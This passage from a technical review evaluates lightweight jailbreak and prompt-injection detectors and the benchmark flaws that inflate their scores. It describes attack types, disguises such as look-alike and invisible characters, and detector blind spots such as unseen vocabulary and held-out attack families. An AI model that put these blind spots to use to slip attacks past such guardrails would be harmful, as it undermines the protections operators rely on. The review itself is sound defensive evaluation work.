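$$s(\mathbf{x})=\begin{cases}\max_j f_j(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } \max_j f_j(\mathbf{x})\ge 0.5,\\[4pt] \frac{1}{l}\sum_j f_j(\mathbf{x}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose MoJE's experts return 0.03, 0.08, 0.91 and 0.12. The score is 0.91, so MoJE flags the prompt. If the third expert returned 0.41 instead, the score would be the average, 0.16, and the prompt would pass. An average of numbers below 0.5 is always below 0.5, so MoJE flags a prompt exactly when at least one expert would. The averaging changes only how MoJE ranks the prompts it lets through, which affects its AUC.

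To cover a new attack, an operator collects examples of it, trains a fifth classifier on them and the benign prompts, and adds that classifier's probability to the list. The other four classifiers stay the same. The new classifier can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate can rise or stay the same but cannot fall.

### Results close to the training data

Cornacchia and colleagues held back 20% of each dataset for testing. MoJE caught 90% of the attacks with a precision of 0.97. The first Llama Guard caught 36% with a precision of 0.95, and Protect AI's detector caught 57% with a precision of 0.69. The paper also tests services from OpenAI and Azure, but their precision is not comparable with MoJE's. Their accuracy figures are possible only if about half of their test prompts were attacks, compared with about 4% for the other detectors.

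MoJE's mixture contributed little. A single logistic regression trained on all the data caught about three fewer of the roughly 540 attacks than MoJE, though it raised more false alarms. A single XGBoost model had nearly the same AUC as MoJE (0.9946 against 0.9947).

In a side experiment, Cornacchia and colleagues replaced word counts with counts of 370 single characters, and MoJE still reached an AUC of 0.98. Character counts capture a prompt's length and punctuation but very little about what it asks for, which suggests that the classifiers were using style. The attack and benign datasets probably differ a good deal in style, which gives a classifier trained on them an advantage over a guardrail trained elsewhere.

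In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny tested random forests, XGBoost, neural networks and a lookup of the most similar known prompts, using four embedding models. Their best detector was a random forest trained on embeddings from a Snowflake model. The training data combined Shen and colleagues' prompts, 126 jailbreaks generated with the testing tool garak, and a public dataset of 666 jailbreaks and 640 benign prompts. On the JailbreakHub test set, the random forest had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.30 for the best ready-made detector, Meta's first Prompt Guard.

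However, JailbreakHub is Shen and colleagues' collection, which was also the main source of training data. Galinkin and Sablotny report miss rates that, for all the detectors, correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 666, the size of the collection's first set of jailbreaks. They therefore seem to have tested on the entire set, including prompts the forest was trained on.

Memorisation would explain the forest's low miss rate. On the 20% of the combined data that Galinkin and Sablotny held back, the forest missed 21.9% of jailbreaks. Now suppose that 80% of the JailbreakHub jailbreaks were in its training data, that it caught all of those, and that it missed 21.9% of the rest. The expected number of misses is

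$$0.2\times 666\times 0.219\approx 29,$$

and the forest did miss 29. The exact match may be luck, since the same reasoning predicts about 11 false alarms and the forest raised 24. A second forest, on different embeddings, doesn't fit the explanation at all: it wrongly flagged 14% of benign prompts on JailbreakHub but under 1% on the held-back data. Still, 22% is a more credible estimate than 4% of how many new jailbreaks of this type the Snowflake forest would miss.

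This matters for users of the product because NVIDIA reports the JailbreakHub figures for its random forest. If one prompt in a hundred is an attack, those figures imply a precision of 70%, but the error rates on held-out data imply only 46%. NVIDIA's documentation describes the forest as "the best-known, publicly-available model for detecting LLM jailbreak attempts".

Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, also report that random forests on embeddings beat ready-made detectors. They pooled 467,057 prompts from six datasets and split them at random, so the test set contained no prompts from a new source. They report a precision and recall of 0.867 and an AUC of 0.764 for their best forest. A detector that caught 86.7% of attacks at that precision would have an AUC of at least 0.83, so the reported recall is probably an average over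 attacks and benign prompts. If they calculated the AUC from yes-or-no predictions, the forest caught only about 57% of attacks.

Ayub and Majumdar's plots of the embeddings showed no straight boundary between attacks and benign prompts. Corll (2026) therefore asked in *The Mirror Design Pattern* whether a linear classifier could work with different features and cleaner data. Corll's detector checks a prompt for up to 15,000 sequences of three to five characters, and a linear support vector machine (SVM) adds up the weights of those that occur. Some disguises that break up whole words leave character sequences intact.

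Corll trained the SVM on 5,000 prompts, grouped by eight types of prompt injection and four languages. Within each group, benign prompts matched the attacks in format, topic and approximate length, which made it harder for the SVM to tell them apart by those features. On 524 held-out prompts with the same attack types and languages, the SVM caught 96% of attacks, while the 22-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 caught 44%. The SVM took 0.13 milliseconds for a typical prompt, and Prompt Guard 2 took 49 milliseconds. A set of 75 handwritten patterns caught only 14% of attacks, so the SVM's ability to detect them came mostly from its learned weights.

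*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) averages the outputs of three recurrent networks that process a prompt both forwards and backwards. Together the networks have about 47 million parameters and take about 50 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. The training data came from many public datasets, with a limit of 8,000 prompts per source. GuardNet had its best F1, 0.92, on 50 test prompts that a language model had written for the project, but Protect AI's ready-made detector had an F1 of 1.00 on the same prompts. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that some of these prompts may repeat publicly known attacks.

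### Unequal training data, definitions and thresholds

Most of these comparisons favour the light detector, because it was trained on data from the test set's sources while the guardrail is used as shipped. From that data, the detector learns the typical wording of the attacks, the style of the benign prompts and the labelling rules. In Shen and colleagues' data, for instance, a prompt from the website FlowGPT counts as a jailbreak if users tagged it as one. A classifier trained on these labels can learn what those users tended to tag, but a guardrail from another company may have had no such examples.

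The guardrail may also have an undisclosed advantage if its developers trained it on the public datasets used in the test. Cornacchia and colleagues admit that this makes their comparison of overall scores less rigorous. Neves and colleagues suspect that Protect AI's perfect score came from memorised public prompts. Corll found that such leaks can easily happen by accident, as 18.6% of the test data in an early version of the project was also in the training data of a comparison classifier. Corll then made sure that no exact copies remained, but there may still be close variants.

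Different definitions of an attack can matter even more. Corll's SVM and Prompt Guard 2 each caught only about 21% of a set of paraphrased prompts from JailbreakBench. Corll inspected the prompts, found plain requests for things such as bomb-making instructions, and excluded the result because these are not prompt injections. The reason is sound, although Corll applied it after seeing the scores. Neves and colleagues used JBB-Behaviors, the same benchmark's list of requests, as their main test on unseen data. Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 0.00 there, which they interpret as a complete failure to generalise, but a detector meant only for prompt injections should let plain harmful requests through.

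The definition of a benign prompt can cause the same problem. Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 51% of the benign prompts in JailbreakHub. Many of these prompts come from websites where people share elaborate chatbot instructions, which may look like attempts to override earlier instructions. The random forest's training data included similar prompts labelled as benign.

Differences in thresholds also make these comparisons less fair. Corll used Prompt Guard 2 at its default threshold, where it wrongly flagged 5% of benign prompts, against 11% for the SVM. Some of the SVM's higher recall therefore comes from flagging prompts more readily. The 52-point gap is too wide to dismiss for this reason, but Corll does not report how much of it would remain if both had the same false positive rate. In the GuardNet study, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased GuardNet's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92 on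 the 50 prompts used to choose the threshold. A competitor left at its default threshold could therefore score that much lower even if it ranked prompts just as well.

These studies give some support to the idea that training data matter more than model size. When Corll trained the same type of classifier on matched examples instead of unmatched ones, its F1 rose from 0.788 to 0.837. An early GuardNet network went from 0.46 to 0.87 on a held-out set after Neves and colleagues added new training sources without changing its design. But better data can raise scores by covering more of the attacks in the test, without helping a detector recognise attacks it has never seen. Measuring that ability requires excluding a whole family of attacks from training. Corll's training data include all eight attack types in the test, and MoJE's main test uses the same four attack datasets as its training data.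 A fair comparison of the designs would also require retraining every system on the same data.

### Results on other material

Every study except Ayub and Majumdar's includes a test less closely tied to the training data. The table compares each light detector with its strongest competitor or a particularly relevant one.

| Study | Test material | Light detector | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornacchia and colleagues | AART, AttaQ and XSTest | MoJE: recall 7%, 0%, 0% | Llama Guard: recall 84%, 85%, 78% |
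| Galinkin and Sablotny | ToxicChat | Forest on NVIDIA embeddings: recall 70%, FPR 4.6% | Prompt Guard: recall 81%, FPR 2.0% |
| Corll | 2,386 benign security documents | SVM: FPR 52% | Prompt Guard 2: FPR 21% |
| Neves and colleagues | JBB-Behaviors | GuardNet: recall 85%, FPR 53% | Mistral-7B as a judge: recall 87%, FPR 19% |

MoJE detected very few of the harmful requests that make up AART, even though one of its four experts had trained on harmful requests from AdvBench. The test suited Llama Guard, which detects harmful content. Cornacchia and colleagues note that the prompts may also have been less new to Llama Guard than to MoJE.

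The Snowflake forest, which did best on JailbreakHub, caught only 19% of ToxicChat's jailbreaks. It also flagged just 0.24% of the benign prompts, so a strict threshold may be partly responsible. A strict threshold can't explain why the forest on NVIDIA's embeddings did worse than Prompt Guard, because that forest both caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms.

Corll's documents include reports and manuals that quote or discuss attacks. The SVM flagged about half of these documents because it detects an attack's character sequences even when the text only quotes them. A much stricter threshold reduced the false positive rate to 12%, lower than Prompt Guard 2's at its default setting, but Corll does not give the recall at that threshold. An application used by security staff would need another check after either detector.

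GuardNet did better than the three ready-made encoders on JBB-Behaviors, with an AUC of 0.747 against 0.650 for the best of them. Its F1 of 0.714 is much less impressive, because half of the 200 prompts are harmful and flagging them all would give 0.667. Neves and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave GuardNet its highest F1 on these same prompts. The harmful prompts are plain requests, which are a poor test of whether a detector recognises jailbreaks.

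### How well adding an expert worked

After MoJE did poorly on new datasets, Cornacchia and colleagues trained three more experts for it, one each for AART, AttaQ and XSTest. Its recall rose from 7% to 94% on AART, from 0% to 60% on AttaQ and from 0% to 47% on XSTest. It still flagged almost none of the questions in BoolQ, a benign dataset. An operator with labelled examples of a new attack can therefore add useful protection against similar prompts without retraining a large model, which is the best-supported practical claim in these studies.

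The new experts were trained on the datasets used in the test, so the higher recall no longer measures performance on unfamiliar data. The improvement also varied a lot, with MoJE overtaking Llama Guard on AART but remaining well behind it on AttaQ. On XSTest, where both had a false positive rate of 8.6%, Llama Guard caught 78% of the attacks and MoJE caught 47%, even with an expert trained for that dataset. Cornacchia and colleagues conclude that prompts like these, where harmful and harmless requests share much of their vocabulary, still require a guardrail based on a large language model.

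## Leaving out one dataset at a time

Most of the lightweight detectors that beat off-the-shelf guardrails were trained on prompts from the same sources as the test prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this overlap raises an activation probe's scores. The probe scored almost perfectly in an ordinary test but much worse on datasets left out of its training data.

### How the test works

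Fomin, who presented the study at an ICLR 2026 workshop, combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email, a document or a tool's output. Five datasets contain only benign text, such as the Enron emails and the Dolly instructions.

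The main probe is a logistic regression on the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin ran the model on each prompt, recorded 4,096 activations from its last layer at the end of the user's message, and trained the probe on them.

The ordinary test was five-fold cross-validation. Fomin shuffled all the prompts together, split them into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) splits the prompts by source instead:

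1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been the test set once, then pool the scores.

Pooling is necessary because AUC can't be computed on a dataset with only attacks or only benign prompts. Accuracy on such a dataset is the recall if the prompts are all attacks, or the share of prompts the classifier lets through if they are all benign.

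Mosscap, a set of about 10,000 attempts to make a model reveal a password, shows why random splits make the test too easy. Fomin put the same system prompt, containing the same password, in front of every attempt, and all of them count as malicious. After a random split, a classifier that has only learned to recognise this system prompt will flag every Mosscap prompt in the test, whatever the user wrote. A classifier trained without Mosscap cannot learn to associate this system prompt with malicious prompts.

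Twelve of the 18 datasets contain only one class, so the dataset alone often determines a prompt's label. Given the dataset sizes and attack shares that Fomin lists, a detector that scored each prompt only by the share of attacks in its dataset would have an AUC of 0.974. If it flagged every prompt from datasets that are mostly attacks, its accuracy would be 90%. A high cross-validation score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned anything about attacks.

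### How far the scores fell

Fomin repeated the comparison with probes on three other models.

| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models score almost the same under cross-validation, but the two larger ones do better than the two small ones under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. An even larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, brought no further improvement, with an AUC of 0.910 in a partial run.

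The pooled AUC may exaggerate the gap. Each round of LODO trains a new classifier, and pooling compares one classifier's score for an attack with another's score for a benign prompt. If the classifiers give scores in different ranges, the AUC falls even if each ranks prompts well. The best threshold did vary, from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

The choice of layer has the opposite effect. Fomin chose each model's layer by LODO accuracy, and so tuned the probe on the test results. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, a study of image classifiers under distribution shift, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) do not accept this as a valid way to benchmark a method. On Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% depending on the layer, so this tuning could make a noticeable difference.

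The probe also generalised unevenly, which the averages don't show. The next table compares its accuracy on each of six datasets with and without that dataset's own training data. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy under LODO |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed attacks and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
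| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (benign emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Leaving Enron out of training raises false positives from 0.8% to 17.4%. The other large sources of emails are LLMail, which contains only injection attacks, and BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. Without Enron, the training data contain few harmless emails, so the probe may learn to associate the email format itself with attacks.

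The probe caught 90.8% of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On the two main jailbreak datasets, its accuracy was 78.6% for WildJailbreak and 55.8% for a multilingual collection by the user yanismiraoui. Flagging every prompt in the WildJailbreak sample would give a higher accuracy, 90.5%, because that share of the sample is malicious.

These figures also depend on which token and which model the activations come from. Taking activations from the last token, after the markers that introduce the model's reply, raised recall on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0% but cut it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A probe's average is a poor guide to its performance on any particular source, so one would have to test it on the data that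 matter to the application.

Ready-made detectors can be just as uneven. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set the thresholds of Protect AI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 to flag 1% of benign prompts from one dataset, then kept them fixed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack.

Fomin checked whether the single-class datasets caused the whole gap by looking only at datasets that contain both classes. Without BIPIA, which is nearly all malicious, accuracy on these datasets still fell by an average of 12.5 points. Part of that drop may come from the datasets' different labelling rules rather than from poor generalisation.

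Duplicates make LODO slightly too easy. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset. These copies stay in the training data when one dataset is left out, although Fomin writes that LODO eliminates this leakage. Removing them would probably raise the false positive rate under LODO. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes a stricter check for another probe, which looks for any run of 13 words that a test prompt shares with the training pool, and for close matches in meaning.

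### What the probe learned about datasets

To test how well the activations identify a prompt's source dataset, Fomin trained another logistic regression to predict it. The regression was right for 89.1% of prompts using the same activations as the probe, and for 96.6% using features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

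Researchers in computer vision have used this test since Torralba and Efros introduced it as "Name That Dataset" in 2011. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a neural network could identify which of three large image collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy. According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers have since applied the test to data as varied as brain scans and licence plates.

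Being able to identify a dataset from the activations does not prove that the probe uses that information, because emails and trivia questions differ in ways that any good representation will capture. Fomin tested this more directly by finding the 16 directions in activation space that best distinguish the datasets. They accounted for 9.2% of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions, so the probe does use some information that identifies datasets.

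Fomin then examined the individual features of a classifier trained on the sparse autoencoder. Let $w_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ after training on all the data, and $w_j^{(-d)}$ its coefficient after training without dataset $d$. The *retention* is the part of the coefficient that remains:

$$\text{retention of } j \text{ without } d=\frac{w_j^{(-d)}}{w_j}.$$

If a coefficient falls from 10 to 0.3 when one dataset is removed, its retention is 3%, and nearly all of the feature's apparent value came from that dataset. Negative retention means a feature that had indicated an attack now indicates a benign prompt, or the reverse. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 50%.

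By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 30% and 56% with a cutoff of 70%. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on benign prompts, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made them look useful.

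"Shortcut" is a somewhat loaded term for a feature with low retention. Six of the 14 features depended on Mosscap, which supplies almost all the password-extraction attacks. A feature that correctly recognises requests for passwords would also lose most of its coefficient without Mosscap, because the remaining training data contains few such requests. Low retention shows that a feature depends on one source, but not whether the feature detects a formatting quirk or a real attack found only in that source.

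The shortcuts do not explain the gap either. When Fomin removed all 14, the average AUC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven attempts to close the gap

If a classifier learns too much about where its prompts came from, researchers can try hiding that information or changing how much each source counts. Fomin tested seven such methods, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

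| Repair | Change in overall LODO performance (points) |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best distinguish datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
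| Setting the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None came close to making up the 8.4 points lost on Llama. Removing the 16 directions raised recall on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions instead made almost no difference, an average of 0.02 points across ten random sets. Some of the information that identifies a dataset is evidently also useful for recognising attacks, so deleting it helps with some sources and harms others.

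Fomin did not tune exhaustively, but earlier work found a similar result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare plain training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, holding out one source at a time. Carefully tuned plain training performed as well as the specialised methods, including the adversarial training that disappointed in Fomin's experiments. Many of the gains reported earlier for specialised methods probably came from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned baseline.

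### A linear probe against more complex classifiers

Fomin also compared classifiers on the internals of Llama-3.1-8B under LODO. The simplest, a logistic regression on raw activations, had the highest AUC at 0.912. A two-layer neural network had 0.841, and a logistic regression on sparse-autoencoder features had 0.838.

The logistic regression's advantage over the neural network is smaller than the AUC suggests. At a threshold of 0.5, the logistic regression was right for 81.8% of prompts and the network for 80.1%. The network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets (Fomin merged the smallest into Mosscap for these tests). The logistic regression had higher overall accuracy mainly because it caught 71.4% of LLMail's injected emails, against 45.8% for the network. Without LLMail, the network's average accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points higher than the logistic regression's.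 The results support using the simpler classifier because it does about as well, but they don't show that it is reliably better at detecting jailbreaks.

The sparse-autoencoder result also depends on the model. On Gemma-3-27B, the classifier using sparse-autoencoder features averaged 76.2% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for the classifier using raw activations.

An even simpler detector needs no fitted coefficients at all. It computes the average activation vector $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ for each class $c$ (attacks and benign prompts) and measures how far a new prompt's vector $\mathbf h$ is from each average. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the activations vary and correlate, as described by their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

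$$d_c(\mathbf h)=\sqrt{(\mathbf h-\boldsymbol\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf h-\boldsymbol\mu_c)}.$$

The distance method gives each input the label of the closer average. Its mean accuracy was 76.0%, 5.8 points below the logistic regression. Most of the deficit came from indirect injections in BIPIA and LLMail. On WildJailbreak the two were almost equal (78.1% and 78.6%), and the distance method raised fewer false alarms on all five benign datasets. But it caught only 36.5% of the multilingual jailbreaks, while the logistic regression caught 55.8%.

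All of these methods use the activations of a large pretrained model. The study shows that little may be needed on top of an 8-billion-parameter model. It does not show whether such a model is needed, because Fomin did not train a word-count classifier or a fine-tuned encoder on the same data.

### The probe against ready-made guardrails

For comparison, Fomin tested the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The comparison with the judge is particularly informative because the probe uses activations from the same model.

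At its default threshold of 0.5, the probe caught more jailbreaks than any of the three guardrails (71.2%) but also flagged more benign prompts (6.8%). At the stricter threshold of 0.9, it caught 59.5% with a false positive rate of 3.7%, close to the judge's 60.0% and 4.4%. In an appendix, Fomin compares them more cleanly by setting the probe's threshold separately to match each guardrail's false positive rate.

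| Shared false positive rate | Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Prompted judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
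| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

On jailbreaks, the probe clearly beat Llama Guard and was about level with the judge. It also caught many more indirect injections than the judge, though that result depends heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. At the strictest false-alarm rate, 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2, a small encoder that runs on its own, caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe.

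The guardrails' intended uses explain some of the differences. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) introduced Prompt Guard 2 to detect only explicit jailbreaking techniques, whereas Llama Guard is a content filter. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports that the original Llama Guard's training data contained no jailbreak attacks, but this may not be true of version 3.

Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password extraction may be misleading. Fomin gave it the system prompt along with the user's message, and every attack used the same system prompt, which mentions secrets and ignoring the user's instructions. That prompt may alone have triggered the detector. Protect AI's and deepset's detectors also caught 100% of these attacks.

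Protect AI's detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, was a stronger competitor to the probe on jailbreaks than either of the 8-billion-parameter alternatives. In a separate comparison, it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of benign prompts, while the probe caught 68.0% and flagged 6.5%. This is surprising because Protect AI says the detector does not cover jailbreaks. However, about a third of the attacks in this category come from the yanismiraoui collection, whose full name is "prompt_injections", so the category may overlap with what the detector was built for. The detector missed every plain harmful request and 92% of indirect injections.

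The comparison could be biased in either direction. Fomin tested the probe only on sources missing from its training data, but Meta and Protect AI may have trained their models on some of these public datasets. But Fomin also works at a security company and designed the benchmark around attacks on AI agents, which Llama Guard and Prompt Guard weren't built for. Neither could process the tool descriptions in InjecAgent.

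The matched rates also depend on the choice of benign text. At the default threshold, Enron emails account for about 63% of the probe's false alarms. Without them, its false positive rate would be about 3.4% instead of 6.8%. To reach 0.4% on the full mixture, Fomin had to set the threshold high enough that the probe flagged almost none of the emails, which may have made the probe miss many jailbreaks. A chatbot that receives few emails could use a lower threshold, but its guardrails' false positive rates would also be different.

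Curated prompts can instead make the false positive rate look too low. Under LODO, the probe flagged only 0.4% of Dolly, another of Fomin's benign sources. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a similar linear probe to flag 5% of Dolly prompts. That probe flagged 12% to 20% of the benign prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users, depending on the underlying model. A chatbot operator may thus learn very little from a false positive rate matched on Dolly.

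### Leaving out whole categories

Fomin also left out all the datasets in a category at once, which comes closer than LODO to testing on held-out families. Overall accuracy fell another 2.6 points from its LODO level, and pooled AUC another 2.8.

Recall on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out of training. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% when the jailbreak category was left out, but that category contained only WildJailbreak and the yanismiraoui collection. Jayavibhav and Qualifire, which Fomin lists as mixed datasets, also contain jailbreaks and apparently stayed in the training data. The one-point drop is therefore weak evidence of how the probe handles unfamiliar jailbreaks.

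Tehabsim and colleagues tested a linear probe on a harder task. They trained it on 800 malicious prompts, mostly plain harmful requests, and 800 benign ones, then tested it on twelve jailbreak families absent from the training data. Its average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.95 across four models. But with thresholds set on real users' prompts for a nominal false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 19% to 42% of attacks, averaged over the families. It caught none of the prompts from SAA, an attack that combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix.

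At that 1% rate, the probe had the highest average recall on three of the four models among four detectors that use a model's internals. The other three detectors were more elaborate. One used gradients, one used hidden states, and one, called MTK, used the prompt's path through the layers. At 5%, MTK led on three models. Tehabsim and colleagues caution against ranking the detectors because they had to adapt some of the methods. A perplexity filter, far simpler than all four, caught every SAA prompt at the 1% rate on three models, though it missed most fluent attacks.

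Holding out attack families can also give much better results if the benign prompts come from a familiar source. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector called AdvGuard, which was tested with each of four attack families left out of training in turn. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. But the benign prompts for training and testing came from one shared pool, so AdvGuard could have succeeded by learning what that pool looks like and flagging anything else. LODO is more demanding because it also tests classifiers on benign sources they have never seen.

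Neither Fomin nor Tehabsim and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to the detector. Their test prompts existed before the probes did, and nobody rewrote the ones the probes caught. Fomin warns that a classifier that scores similarly under cross-validation and LODO may still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

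## Word-count classifiers on unfamiliar sources and disguised text

Unlike Fomin, Majhi and colleagues tested word-count classifiers. They compared five of them with three fine-tuned language models on prompts from nine public sources. The word-count classifiers did about as well as the language models on familiar sources, much worse on unfamiliar ones and, with one exception, much better on disguised text. The last two results are weaker evidence than they appear because the held-out attacks were mostly of a different kind from those in training, and the detectors probably did not all train on the same data.

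### The classifiers and the three tests

In its usual form, the TF-IDF weight of term $t$ in prompt $d$ is

$$\text{tfidf}(t,d)=\text{tf}(t,d)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)},$$

where $\text{tf}$ counts the term's occurrences in the prompt, $N$ is the number of training prompts and $\text{df}$ is the number that contain the term. If $N$ is 1,000, each occurrence of a term found in 10 prompts adds 4.6, while each occurrence of a term found in 900 adds only 0.1. Majhi and colleagues used single words and word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, or both, for a total of about 5,000 to 20,000 terms. They also added eight general measurements, such as the prompt's length and its share of punctuation and capital letters.

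Three of the five classifiers are linear SVMs, like Corll's detector. A linear SVM is trained to separate the two classes with the widest possible gap. The fourth, LightGBM, uses decision trees, like the XGBoost experts in MoJE, so it can also use combinations of words, and the fifth is a random forest. The fastest SVM took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt on a CPU. LightGBM took 49 milliseconds, about as long as the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B on a graphics card.

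The other two language models were DeBERTa and Mamba-130M. Mamba-130M is a small model that processes text in order and updates a running state instead of comparing every token with every other. Majhi and colleagues trained only small added matrices for DeBERTa and Gemma, using one fixed configuration, and they acknowledge that more tuning might improve the results.

The first test used a random split of 43,523 unique prompts, 55% of them attacks. In the second, the classifiers were trained on four sources and tested on the other five. The third used disguised copies of the random split. Each "a", "e", "o" and "s" had a 30% chance of being replaced by a look-alike character, each word had a 15% chance of a typing error, and there was about one invisible character for every 50 visible ones.

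| Detector | F1, random split | F1, held-out sources | Recall, held-out sources | Benign prompts flagged, held-out (of 100) | F1, disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27.0% | 7 | 0.910 |
| SVM on characters | 0.959 | 0.388 | 24.1% | 1 | 0.933 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26.0% | 3 | 0.948 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 6.0% | 0 | 0.939 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.645 | 47.9% | about 19 | 0.684 |
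| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 66.5% | about 22 | 0.687 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 97.5% | 42 | 0.927 |
| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 100% | 100 | 0.697 |

On the random split, all the classifiers are within 1.5 points of one another. A classifier can do fairly well there using only a few telltale words. A logistic regression limited to ten TF-IDF terms had an F1 of 0.784, and one with 100 terms reached 0.896.

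On the held-out sources, attacks make up 97% of the test set, and no classifier has a higher F1 than flagging every prompt would. Recall and false alarms are more informative, though the false alarm figures here are mostly calculated from the published recall and precision. The detectors that caught more attacks generally also flagged more benign prompts, so different thresholds may explain part of the spread in recall. They don't explain all of it, because Gemma caught many more attacks than DeBERTa with a similar number of false alarms. The false positive rates are rough because they are based on only 100 benign prompts. Those prompts all come from JBB-Behaviors, which pairs its harmful requests with benign ones on similar topics, so the rates are also a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

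### Confident errors and the cascade

Terms that never occurred in training add nothing to a word-count classifier's score. Suppose someone asks a chatbot guarded by an SVM for instructions to build a pipe bomb, and the SVM's training prompts never mentioned pipe bombs. The score then depends on words such as "give" and "instructions", which are common in ordinary prompts, and on measurements such as length, which is also ordinary here. As a result, the score is well on the benign side of the SVM's decision threshold.

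Majhi and colleagues turned SVM scores into probabilities by checking how often validation prompts with similar scores were attacks. The validation prompts came from the training sources, where a score like the pipe-bomb request's nearly always belonged to a benign prompt. The request might therefore get an attack probability of 3%, which would be accurate for the old sources but badly wrong for the new ones. A prompt full of harmless words can get the same score as one whose decisive words are missing from the vocabulary. Majhi and colleagues call this *confident miscalibration*.

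They did not measure how many words in the missed attacks were new. On the held-out sources, a logistic regression with 500 TF-IDF terms had an F1 of 0.392, and one with 20,000 terms had 0.303. A larger vocabulary leaves fewer unknown words, so missing vocabulary is probably not the only cause of the missed attacks.

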